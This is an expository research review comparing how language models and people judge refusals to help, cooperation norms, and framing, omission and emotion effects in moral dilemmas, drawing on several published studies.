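In most families, the newer or larger model was closer to Simple Standing. Phi-3.5 Mini approved of 3% of refusals to help a bad person, while Phi-4 approved of 53%. Approval also rose from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Part of the increase came from models being more lenient towards refusals in general, since GPT-4o also approved of 20% of refusals to help a good person, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the gap between approval of the two kinds of refusal also grew, from 28 to 49 percentage points, so GPT-4o took more account of the recipient's reputation.

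This trend may not hold for current models. The sample included only two models from most families, often differing in both size and version, and the Gemma and Llama families don't follow the trend. All 21 models date from 2023 to early 2025.

### Names and circumstances

Each model's answers vary a good deal around its average. At temperature zero, Phi-4 mostly gives a firm "good" to some versions of the story and a firm "bad" to others, so its 0.53 doesn't reflect indecision about each refusal.

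Some of that variation comes from the characters' names. Pires and colleagues found that changing the gender or region the names suggested shifted the models' average verdicts by up to almost 10%. Models were more likely to approve when a woman refused to help a man than when a man refused to help a woman. Nothing else in the story changed, so the difference is hard to justify by the refusal itself.

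The circumstances mattered more. In some prompts, the recipient only asked for help. In others, the recipient needed money to eat, and the benefit of helping was said to be greater than the cost. Models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad person with both details than with neither. This seems much more reasonable, because Ben can miss a football match without coming to harm, and many people who would let him miss it would still buy him dinner if he were hungry.

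Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small gave fairly stable verdicts across these changes, while Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B were especially sensitive to them. Even if Llama 3.3 70B gives a favorable verdict on Ana, it might not give one on someone else who refuses a similar request.

### How verdicts could change cooperation

Reputations influence who gets help, so a norm that many people share could change how much a whole population cooperates. Pires and colleagues studied this with a mathematical model of 100 people who repeatedly play the donation game. Each person follows one of three strategies: help everyone, help no one, or discriminate by helping only those with a good reputation. The payoff of a strategy *s* is

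*F*ₛ = *b* × *R*ₛ − *c* × *D*ₛ

where *R*ₛ is the probability that a person using the strategy receives help, *D*ₛ is the probability that they give it, and *b* and *c* are the benefit and cost of helping. If we leave out the small chance that someone fails to help by mistake,

*R*ₛ = (share who help everyone) + (share who discriminate) × *r*ₛ

where *r*ₛ is the probability that a person using the strategy has a good reputation. The norm influences payoffs through *r*ₛ.

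From time to time, a person compares payoffs with someone else and may copy that person's strategy. Copying is more likely the higher the other person's payoff is. If the other person's payoff is higher by 1, the probability of copying is 73%. People also occasionally switch to a random strategy.

If *b* = 5, *c* = 1, and almost everyone discriminates and has a good reputation, a discriminator receives 5 and gives up 1, for a payoff of 4. Someone who never helps gives up nothing and receives 5 × *r*, so they do better than a discriminator only if *r* is above 0.8. Under all four norms, a person who keeps refusing good people has an *r* close to zero and does badly. With Llama 2 7B's verdicts, *r* is about 0.85, which gives defectors a payoff of about 4.25, more than discriminators get. In the full model, cooperation fails completely under Llama 2 7B's norm.

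The researchers measured cooperation as the long-run probability that a donor helps. When everyone shares the same opinion of each person, the benefit of help is five times its cost, and error rates are 1%, this probability is about 0.96 under Stern Judging, 0.75 under Simple Standing, 0.51 under Image Score and 0.24 under Shunning.

Image Score and Shunning do worse because bad reputations spread under both. Under Image Score, a discriminator who refuses to help a bad person gets a bad reputation, and other discriminators may then refuse to help that discriminator. Under Shunning, anyone who deals with a bad person gets a bad reputation, whether they help or refuse, so one mistake can damage the reputation of everyone who later has to deal with the person who made it.

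The advantage of Stern Judging over Simple Standing is less obvious, since Ana's refusal counts as good under both. But helping Ben also counts as good under Simple Standing, so people who help everyone keep their good reputations and can become common. Once they make up more than four-fifths of the population, a person who never helps gets a payoff above 4 from them alone, even with a bad reputation. Stern Judging makes this less likely, because people who help everyone lose their good reputation whenever they help someone with a bad one.

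Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, found a more general version of this. They examined 1,048,576 combinations of a strategy and a norm across the prisoner's dilemma and two related kinds of game, again with public reputations. In all 1,024 combinations that were both highly cooperative and highly stable, people in good standing helped the good and refused the bad, and the norm gave a good reputation to exactly those who acted as the strategy required. Stern Judging does this for people who discriminate, but Simple Standing doesn't, because it also rewards people who help the bad.

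Even Stern Judging with discriminating donors wasn't stable in every game. In the limit of very small errors, the only strategy that was stable in every game was one in which people with a bad reputation make amends by helping whoever they meet. On this view, whether Ana may refuse Ben depends on her own record as well as his. If she had recently let down a reliable colleague, she should have taken the shift. The prompts in the study of 21 models didn't mention the donor's reputation, so the study can't show whether models would make this distinction.

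In the population model, most of the language models' norms lead to cooperation levels between 0.5 and 0.75. Llama 3.3 70B's norm leads to the most cooperation. Grok 2's norm also leads to a high level, although it doesn't match any of the four standard norms. GPT-4o's norm looks close to Simple Standing but leads to little cooperation, because GPT-4o sometimes approves of refusing to help a good person.

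### When people disagree about Ben

These results assume that all the staff have the same opinion of Ben. Suppose that another colleague, Carl, thinks Ben is good. Under Stern Judging, Carl sees Ana refuse a good person and concludes that she is bad. Dina, like Ana, thinks Ben is bad, so she concludes that Ana is good. The next time Ana needs help, Dina gives it and Carl refuses, so people who disagree about Ana now also disagree about Dina and Carl.

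This is why Stern Judging collapses when reputations are private, meaning that people form their own opinions and don't reconcile them. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm then falls from the highest level to almost none. Simple Standing has the same weakness when someone refuses to help, although it approves of everyone who helps. Image Score avoids the problem because an observer doesn't need an opinion of Ben, so everyone who sees Ana refuse will think badly of her, even if that is unfair. In the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which is close to Image Score, leads to only moderate cooperation, but most of it remains when reputations are private.

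Gossip can restore agreement. In the model, people sometimes adopt another person's opinions, and the probability that two people disagree about someone falls in proportion to *e*⁻ᵗ, where *t* is the average number of times each person has done this. About 37% of the original disagreement remains after one exchange per person, and about 5% after three. The staff of one restaurant might reach that point within a week, while strangers on a large website might never reach it without a public rating system.

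The collapse also depends on the model's details. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) cites theoretical work in which indirect reciprocity maintains cooperation even though people judge each other privately.

### Telling a model to promote cooperation

Pires and colleagues tested whether an extra sentence in the prompt could change the norms of four models. They tried four such instructions:

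- Universalisation: consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone assigned opinions by the same reasoning.
- Empathising: consider what you would have done in the donor's place.
- Signalling: consider whether your opinion clearly rewards cooperation and discourages its opposite.
- Motivation: consider that your opinion can affect whether people help in future, and that the goal is to maximise cooperation.

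The table shows how often each model approved of refusing a bad person.

| Model | No instruction | Universalisation | Empathising | Signalling | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70% | 43% | 68% | 30% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 53% | 47% | 84% | 37% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21% | 15% | 14% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Signalling and motivation had the most consistent effects. Both made refusals less acceptable to the models, and motivation also made Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B more likely to approve of helping a bad person. Overall, motivation moved the models towards Image Score. They seem to have treated praising help and condemning refusals, whoever the recipient is, as the way to get more cooperation.

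In the population model, judging by Image Score is good advice only when reputations are private. When they are public, it leads to less cooperation than Simple Standing or Stern Judging. Telling a model to maximise cooperation could therefore reduce cooperation if doing so leads the model to use Image Score. It might work better to tell the model whether people share their opinions, or which norm to apply.

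The other two instructions had less predictable effects. Asking Phi-4 to put itself in the donor's place made it much more forgiving of refusals. The same instruction made Llama 3.1 8B harsher, even towards people who had helped someone good. Its approval of them fell from 85% to 42%. The universalisation instruction reduced that figure to 2%, so the model condemned almost everyone.

### How people judge a justified refusal

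The study of 21 models had no human participants, so it can't show by itself whether the models judge Ana as people do. But researchers have asked people to judge very similar cases. Researchers call Ana's choice "justified defection" because it counts as good under several norms in the theory.

Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, ran three experiments in Japan, each with 200 participants. One was about a night shift in a restaurant, another about a neighbour who asks for personal advice, and the third about players in a donation game. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how reliable the donor was, how much they liked the donor and how sympathetic they felt towards the donor. The three ratings add up to a score between 3 and 15, with a midpoint of 9. The medians below are calculated from the published regression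 coefficients.

| Donor's choice | Night shift | Advice | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good person | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refuses a good person | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helps a bad person | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a bad person | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The median rating for refusing a bad person was exactly neutral in all three experiments, and the ratings clustered around that point. In the night-shift story, the middle half of the ratings ran from 9 to 11. Most people apparently didn't think the refusal made the donor good or bad. If half the participants had followed Image Score and half Simple Standing, the median could also have been neutral, but the ratings would have formed two groups, one high and one low.

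Tateishi and Imada found much the same with 604 Japanese participants, who rated players in a donation game from 0 to 100. People who had refused to help a bad recipient got roughly neutral ratings, about 16 points higher than people who had refused to help a good one. People who had helped a good recipient were rated only about 4 points higher than people who had helped a bad one.

Ana's own reputation matters too. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki, 2025) collected 1,850 responses to eighteen versions of the night-shift story, in which each worker had a good reputation, a bad one or none. Helping raised a worker's reputation by one level, from bad to neutral or from neutral to good. Refusing usually lowered it by one level, but refusing someone with a bad reputation left it unchanged.

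In a population model with three levels of reputation, this rule led to almost full cooperation under some conditions, with people helping everyone except those with a bad reputation. With different rates of error and random change, cooperation stayed at about a third.

The 2020 study leaves open whether participants were neutral because they didn't know what to think or because they deliberately withheld judgement. One possible reason for their neutrality is that Ana's motive is hard to read. Unlike someone who pays to punish an unfair person, Ana kept her evening free by refusing, so she may have been standing up for her colleagues or just looking after herself. People may also be reluctant to praise punishment at all. Milinski notes that punishing defectors tends to leave a person's reputation unchanged even when the punishment is justified.

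Other experiments have produced different results. In one study that Tateishi and Imada review, participants judged justified defection positively. In a game experiment that Milinski describes, one player in each group had secret instructions to always refuse help. Players who refused to help this person were then refused help almost as often as Image Score predicts. Milinski suggests that people use Image Score, the simpler rule, because it needs less information. To know whether Ana's refusal was justified, you have to know whether Ben's earlier refusals were justified, and so on.

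The players in that game were choosing whom to help, while the participants in the other studies were judging a story. Even in the same people, judgments and choices do not always match. Tateishi and Imada's participants rated a person who had refused to help a good recipient lower than one who had refused to help a bad recipient, yet they were more willing to donate to the person they had rated lower. The researchers have no clear explanation for this.

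### Models and people compared

Averaged over all 21 models, the verdicts look much like people's. The approval rate is 99% for helping a good person, 10% for refusing to help one, 88% for helping a bad person and 42% for refusing to help one. People rate the same four actions high, low, high and neutral, respectively. Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B individually come even closer to people, with approval rates of about 50% for refusing to help a bad person.

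A neutral rating is different from a 50% approval rate. A person who gives Ana 9 out of 15 thinks her refusal is weak evidence of whether she is good or bad. Phi-4 instead labels some refusers good and others bad. If the staff asked it about every refusal, some people would lose their reputations over refusals that most human observers would not have held against them.

The one-word format makes this difference larger because it gives the models no neutral option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to give a verdict, most often when the donor had refused to help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated reason was that it had too little information. The researchers left these answers out of the averages, which was reasonable for measuring a norm with two verdicts but may have removed the answers most like people's.

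The comparison has other weaknesses. The human participants read what the recipient had done to earn a bad reputation, while the models were told only that they had thought the recipient bad. A model might have approved of Ana more readily if its prompt had included the fact that Ben never covers for anyone. All three sets of human ratings also came from Japan, and people elsewhere may be more willing to take sides. A much better test would give the same night-shift story and rating scales to models and to people in several countries.

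The evidence is clearer on helping a bad person, which people rate almost as highly as helping a good one. Most of the models approve of it too. Llama 3.3 70B is the main exception, condemning this kind of help about three-quarters of the time. Its norm leads to the most cooperation when reputations are public, but it is the furthest from human judgement on this question. A developer who wanted a model to judge as people do would therefore want a different verdict on the colleague who eventually takes Ben's shift than a developer who wanted to maximise cooperation in the population model.

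### Whether people would accept the verdict

The population model assumes that everyone consults the same language model and adopts its verdict, but people might use different models. Claude 3.5 Haiku approves of 14% of refusals to help a bad person and Llama 3.3 70B approves of 83%, so the two must disagree on at least about two-thirds of such cases. People who relied on different models could disagree in the way that makes cooperation collapse under Stern Judging.

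People might also ignore the model's verdict. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* describes two experiments on whether people accept someone else's verdict on a justified refusal. In the first, participants read about an employee who refused to help a co-worker with a bad reputation, and then saw a manager judge the refusal good or bad. They were somewhat less willing to accept a negative verdict than a positive one, but whether the manager was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

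In the second experiment, participants saw opposing verdicts from an AI and a human side by side. They preferred the AI's verdict when it approved of the refusal and the human's condemned it, but had no clear preference when the verdicts were reversed. Participants may have taken a human manager's approval as support for revenge and an AI's as the application of a rule, though the experiments didn't test this. If the result holds for chatbots, a model that approves of Ana may have more influence on her colleagues than one that condemns her.

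## How wording, framing and the model's assigned role change its answers

Suppose two of Ana's colleagues ask the same chatbot about her refusal to take Ben's shift. One asks whether it was all right for her to refuse, and the other asks whether it was wrong. A consistent chatbot will say "yes" to one and "no" to the other. If it says "no" to both, the colleagues get opposite verdicts on the same refusal.

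Other changes affect people's judgments. Many people would think worse of Ana for refusing if Ben were her brother, or if he needed the evening to visit his father in hospital. A model that gave the same verdict in these cases would be consistent but would not judge much like people do.

To match people, a model must give consistent answers when a dilemma is paraphrased or its options are reordered without changing the situation. When a change does affect people's answers, the model's answers must shift in the same direction and by about as much. Rewording affects people a little too, so both requirements need a human comparison.

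### A new name for the same game

Changing only a game's name can greatly change how often people cooperate. In *The name of the game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students and Israeli pilots play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each experiment, half the players heard a name that suggested the stock market and half heard one that suggested a community. The Americans played either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game, which had identical rules and payoffs. Roughly two-thirds cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with roughly one-third in the Wall Street Game.

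The name affected the players' behaviour far more than people predicted. Their predictions, which relied on the players' reputations, did not distinguish those who cooperated from those who defected.

The players may not have been making a mistake. They can use a name to guess what the other player will do, and over several rounds it makes sense to cooperate with someone who is likely to cooperate back. A model that ignored the name would be missing information that people use.

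The nearest equivalent for models comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which retold a public goods game as a "community project" in which members made "investments". Llama-3.3-70B contributed 93.5% of its tokens in the original game and 94.0% in the retelling. For o1-mini, the share of free-riders fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. The paper concludes that the story did not significantly alter the models' core behaviour. That is a fair conclusion for Llama, which had little room to contribute more, but o1-mini's fall of 24 percentage points is large. The fall still can't be compared directly with the human result, because the retelling changed much more than the game's name and there was no competitive version to set against it.

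*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that a model could play the same prisoner's dilemma more cooperatively when the story was about friends sharing or the environment.

All of these experiments measured what players did. No study appears to have changed a dilemma's name and then asked people or models to judge the players. A study could do this with John and Bill by calling their show "Wall Street" in half the vignettes and "Community" in the other half. People might blame Bill more for stealing in the "Community" version, because the name made it more reasonable for John to trust him. If people's blame ratings rose by half a point and a model's rose by two points, the model's ratings would have moved in the right direction but too far.

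### Saying "no" and doing nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared how wording affects models and people in several studies. In Study 1, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered the same 22 dilemmas. Nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought, which set self-interest against the good of a group. Most of the other thirteen, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, set costs and benefits against a moral rule.

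The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas, they endorsed inaction more often than people did. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, this was true whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. People also prefer harm through inaction to harm through action, a tendency called omission bias, but it was stronger in the models.

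Rosa's pump, which draws on the well she shares with Karl, shows how to tell omission bias from a bias towards the word "no".

| Situation | Question | What "no" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| The pump is off | Should Rosa switch it on? | It stays off |
| The pump is running | Should Rosa switch it off? | It keeps running |
| The pump is running | Should Rosa leave it running? | She switches it off |

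Someone who wants to protect the well will answer "no", "yes" and "no" to the three questions. Someone who prefers to leave things as they are will answer "no", "no" and "yes", and someone who favours the word "no" will give it all three times. Only the third question distinguishes a preference for inaction from a preference for "no".

In Study 2, Cheung and colleagues gave reworded dilemmas to the models and another 474 people. The models showed both biases, while people's answers stayed relatively stable. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that GPT-4o, unlike the other models, did not favour "no". Study 3 had 491 participants and used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models again showed both biases.

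404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in the everyday conflicts, asking about a behaviour and then about its opposite produced a gap between "yes" and "no" answers of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models. Even the least affected model was about twice as sensitive to the wording as people were.

In the same article's questions about helping others, the models were more altruistic than people only when the altruistic option required no action. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job despite hating it because it helped many people.

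Omission bias matters for any test based on social dilemmas, because cooperating can mean either acting or not acting. Contributing to a common pot requires action, while protecting a shared well requires leaving the pump off. A model with a strong omission bias could therefore seem unusually cooperative in the second dilemma and average in the first. Researchers who want to measure how much a model values cooperation should write both versions.

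Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. One had only been pretrained to predict text. Another was trained further as a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, was instead trained further on people's answers in psychology experiments. The chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases, while the other two did not.

This suggests that training a model to be a good chatbot can introduce the biases. One possible reason is that people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer cautious advice in any one conversation and rarely see what it would have said to the opposite question. But the comparison covers only one family of models. The absence of both biases in the pretrained version also does not by itself mean that its moral judgements are better or more human, since a model that answered at random would show neither bias.

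### Omission bias in a larger set of dilemmas

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them.

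A respondent who says "no" to both shows a bias toward inaction, since the deer lives in one case and dies in the other. Two "yes" answers show a bias toward action. One "yes" and one "no" show a consistent preference about whether the deer lives.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
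| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B gave consistent preferences less than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin for each answer. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model was more consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias but was less consistent than two other models, because it often answered "yes" to both questions.

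These rates are higher than they would be for a typical dilemma. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer each scenario as five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept only the scenarios on which at least two of these philosophers held consistent but opposite views. The average rate of "no" to both was about 30% in the scenarios they kept and about 17% in a random sample of all 657 valid scenarios.

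The measure also can't distinguish omission bias from a preference for the word "no", because inaction is always the answer "no", as in the first two questions about Rosa's pump. GPT-4o-mini's 45% could come from either. Adding a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would help to separate them. The benchmark also has no answers from people, so it can't show whether a rate of 11% is above or below the human rate.

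Lee and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering made them more consistent and reduced omission bias. But when omission bias fell, models sometimes answered "yes" to both questions more often, so a researcher who checked only for omission bias could mistake that fault for an improvement.

### Who tells the story

In a real quarrel, the person who asks for a verdict also chooses how to describe the events. Karl might tell a chatbot that his neighbour Rosa drained their well, while Rosa might say that Karl is blaming her for a broken switch.

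*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) includes a test using conflicts told from both sides. The researchers trained a model to give the same answer when the order of the options changed. The model sided with whoever was telling the story, in both versions, in 45.3% of cases before the training and 44.0% afterwards. It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often after the training, in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. The training evidently didn't teach the model to form its own view of a dispute.

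Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples worked better at keeping it from siding with both narrators, which it then did in only 26.8% of cases. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, far more than before. Being steady in one way doesn't seem to make a model steady in others, so a developer who wants a fair adviser has to test each kind of steadiness.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the underlying conflict the same and varied how the narrator told it and how the prompt asked for a verdict. In many cases, the way the prompt asked for a verdict affected whether the model blamed or exonerated the narrator. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that models' stated views often depended on whether the question was "should they?" or "should they not?" The paper calls for human baselines, which are especially important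 when the narrator changes, because people who hear only one person's side probably also tend to agree with that person.

Models' answers seem to be less stable in difficult cases than in easy ones. Oh and Demberg found that relabelling the options could reverse a model's preferences about driverless cars, but that models remained accurate when the prompt changed in cases that involved no real dilemma. When the labels were letters, Llama 2 7B almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, so its strong preference was for a label. A small push might decide between options that a model finds nearly equal, but such a model should choose each about half the time under either set of labels.

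### Closeness, suffering and consequences

A model that judges as people do should change its answer when some details of a story change. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested three such changes on 22 models. They started with dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. One variation stated the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing greater loss of life. Another described the suffering vividly, such as by mentioning terrified screams. A third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages became "your family".

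Nearly all the models became more likely to choose the rule-breaking option, most of them by 5 to 15 percentage points. Among 132 people who answered twenty of the dilemmas, choices shifted by 12.2 points for closeness, 10.5 for suffering and 8.3 for consequences. The models' shifts were about as large as people's, but on average the models responded most to consequences and least to closeness, the reverse of the human order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the exceptions, responding more strongly to suffering and closeness.

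Models that agreed with people more often on the original dilemmas did not always change their answers more as people did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals, while OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an older and smaller model, agreed on only 35%. But when suffering was made vivid, OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's (0.61) than GPT-4o-mini's did (0.50).

These correlations are quite uncertain. If the 132 people were spread evenly over the four versions, about 33 judged each one. The shift for a single dilemma would then have a standard error of up to 12 percentage points, as large as the average shift. With only twenty dilemmas, a correlation also has to reach about 0.45 before we can be fairly confident it isn't due to chance. Some of the apparent differences between models probably come from noise in the human answers.

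The answer options were also in the first person ("I kill the leader" and "I refuse to kill the leader"), so the study measured choices in imagined situations rather than judgements of someone else. People who would break a rule for their own family may not excuse a stranger who does the same. A test of judgement could describe Karl as Rosa's brother and ask how much more blame she deserves for draining the well.

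### Emotions added to the story

In the punishment game, asking a model to report its own emotion could make it punish more. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, instead gave an emotion to the person telling the story. For example, they added "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" to the front of "buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter". For each situation, GPT-5.1 chose one pleasant and one unpleasant emotion from a list of twelve that included pride, compassion, fear and anger.

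Seven models rated how acceptable the behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 7, with and without the emotion. The table shows the average change for 4,678 contested situations from the Reddit forum. The last row shows the average change for four people who rated 100 of these situations.

| Respondent | After a pleasant emotion | After an unpleasant emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
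| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| People | +0.20 | +0.25 |

Saim and Jiang describe a general pattern in which pleasant emotions make behaviour seem more acceptable and unpleasant ones make it seem less so. In this dataset, four of the seven models followed that pattern. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B became more lenient after both kinds of emotion, as people did on average, and Gemini 3 Flash became slightly harsher after both. The two 8-billion-parameter models reacted most to a pleasant emotion, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly reacted to either.

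The second dataset consists of 1,008 claims about what someone deserves. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Here, adding an unpleasant emotion lowered every model's average rating. Adding the same emotion to every claim in a group sometimes made the unreasonable claims score higher than the reasonable ones. This happened most often with Llama 3.1 8B and unpleasant emotions, in 20% of groups. For GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the rate was 3% or 4%. Having each model rate the unchanged claims a second time would show how many of these reversals are ordinary variation.

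The human comparison included only four people, so it supports few conclusions. When the narrator felt an unpleasant emotion, their average ratings changed by −0.26, +0.31, +0.08 and +0.85. Without the last person, the average change would be only +0.04. Each person also saw all three versions of every situation, so they may have noticed what differed and tried to be consistent. The results show that these four people reacted less strongly than Qwen-3-8B, but not that people in general become more lenient when a narrator is unhappy.

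The emotions may also have been relevant to the judgements. One template began "Out of", followed by the emotion, which made the emotion the motive, and people consider motives when they assign blame. Cutting off your daughter's internet access out of compassion is different from doing it out of anger. Other emotions show how the narrator sees the act. Remorse tended to make behaviour more acceptable to the models, although it is unpleasant, and relief could make behaviour less acceptable. Many people would also think better of Bill if he felt remorse after stealing the $10,000 than if he felt relieved.

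A cleaner test would give the narrator a mood with an unrelated cause. If Bill is sad because his football team lost that morning, his sadness shouldn't affect how much anyone blames him for stealing in the afternoon. Comparing this version with one where he is sad about what he did to John would show whether a model responds to the word "sad" or to the reason for the sadness.

### Judge, adviser, imitator and player

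A model can also answer the same dilemma differently when the prompt gives it a different job. The four main possibilities for the well example are below.

| Role | Example of a question | People to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | How much blame does Rosa deserve? | Onlookers who read the same story |
| Adviser | I share a well with Karl. Should I water tonight? | People who give advice on the same problem |
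| Imitator | How would a participant in this study answer? | A sample of participants |
| Player | You share a well with Karl. Do you water tonight? | People who make the choice themselves |

According to the earlier version of their paper, Cheung and colleagues asked the models for advice in some prompts and asked them to answer as a research participant would in others. Dolan reports that the biases appeared across prompting methods, so telling a model to answer like a person was not enough to make it do so.

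The player's role has produced much larger differences. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, had nine models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in a simulation called MoralSim. Some games were described neutrally, while in others defecting meant breaking a contract with a business partner, violating users' privacy or making a product that harms the environment. The table shows the models' cooperation rate, which is the average of the share of prisoner's dilemma rounds in which they cooperated and the share of their money they contributed in the public goods game.

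| Model | Neutral description | Moral story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Every model cooperated more when the story gave it a moral reason to. Most cooperated most in the contract story, perhaps because the other player was a partner there and a competitor in the other two stories. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the cooperation scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 by only 1.8 percentage points on average. Ideally, models would respond clearly to the story and little to its wording, as these two did.

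This still isn't evidence that the models match people, because no people played these games. The stories also changed more than the game's name, since a signed contract creates a duty that the neutral version lacks. The paraphrase test covered only two models and two set-ups, and it didn't include the kind of reversal between "yes" and "no" that affected the models in Cheung and colleagues' studies.

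DeepSeek-R1's behavior in one role can be a misleading guide to its behavior in another. As an observer in Liu and colleagues' punishment game, it punished slightly unequal divisions far more often than people did. As a player in MoralSim, it cooperated only 15% of the time when the game came with a moral story, and almost never without one. The tasks and prompts differed, so this is not a controlled comparison.

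*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three small models could stand in for human players in 121 two-person games that more than 500 people had played at a festival in Barcelona. Mutual cooperation always earned 10 points and mutual defection 5. The temptation payoff *T* ranged from 5 to 15, and the sucker's payoff *S* from 0 to 10. The human experiment labelled the two choices with colours so that their names would not influence anyone.

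Llama 3.1 8B came closest to people. Its cooperation rates across the games had a 0.89 correlation with human rates, without any descriptions of individual people in the prompt. Qwen2.5 7B came close to what game theory predicts for purely self-interested players, with a correlation of 0.93. Mistral 7B resembled neither people nor the game theory predictions.

Llama's result depended heavily on how the researchers obtained its answers. When they asked only for the label of its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern emerged as they let it write a longer answer, guided it through the reasoning and finally had another model filter out answers with faulty logic. The answers from people in Barcelona were not filtered in this way. The procedure may only remove errors that a person wouldn't make, but the researchers developed it on games for which they already had the human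 results. They have registered predictions for games that people have not yet played, which will be a fairer test.

The correlation of 0.89 also covers games that are not social dilemmas. A prisoner's dilemma here requires *T* above 10 and *S* below 5, which is true of only 25 of the 121 games. In some of the remaining games, a player does better by cooperating whatever the other player does. A model can therefore achieve much of the correlation by cooperating when that raises its own payoff and defecting when it doesn't. The average squared difference between Llama's cooperation rates and people's was 0.031, which corresponds to a typical error of about 18 percentage points per game.

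A model that predicted these choices perfectly might still be a poor judge of the people who made them. About 30% of the players in Barcelona seemed to be trying mainly to finish ahead of the other player. To judge them as people do, a model would have to predict what an onlooker thinks of someone who gives up a better shared outcome to win.
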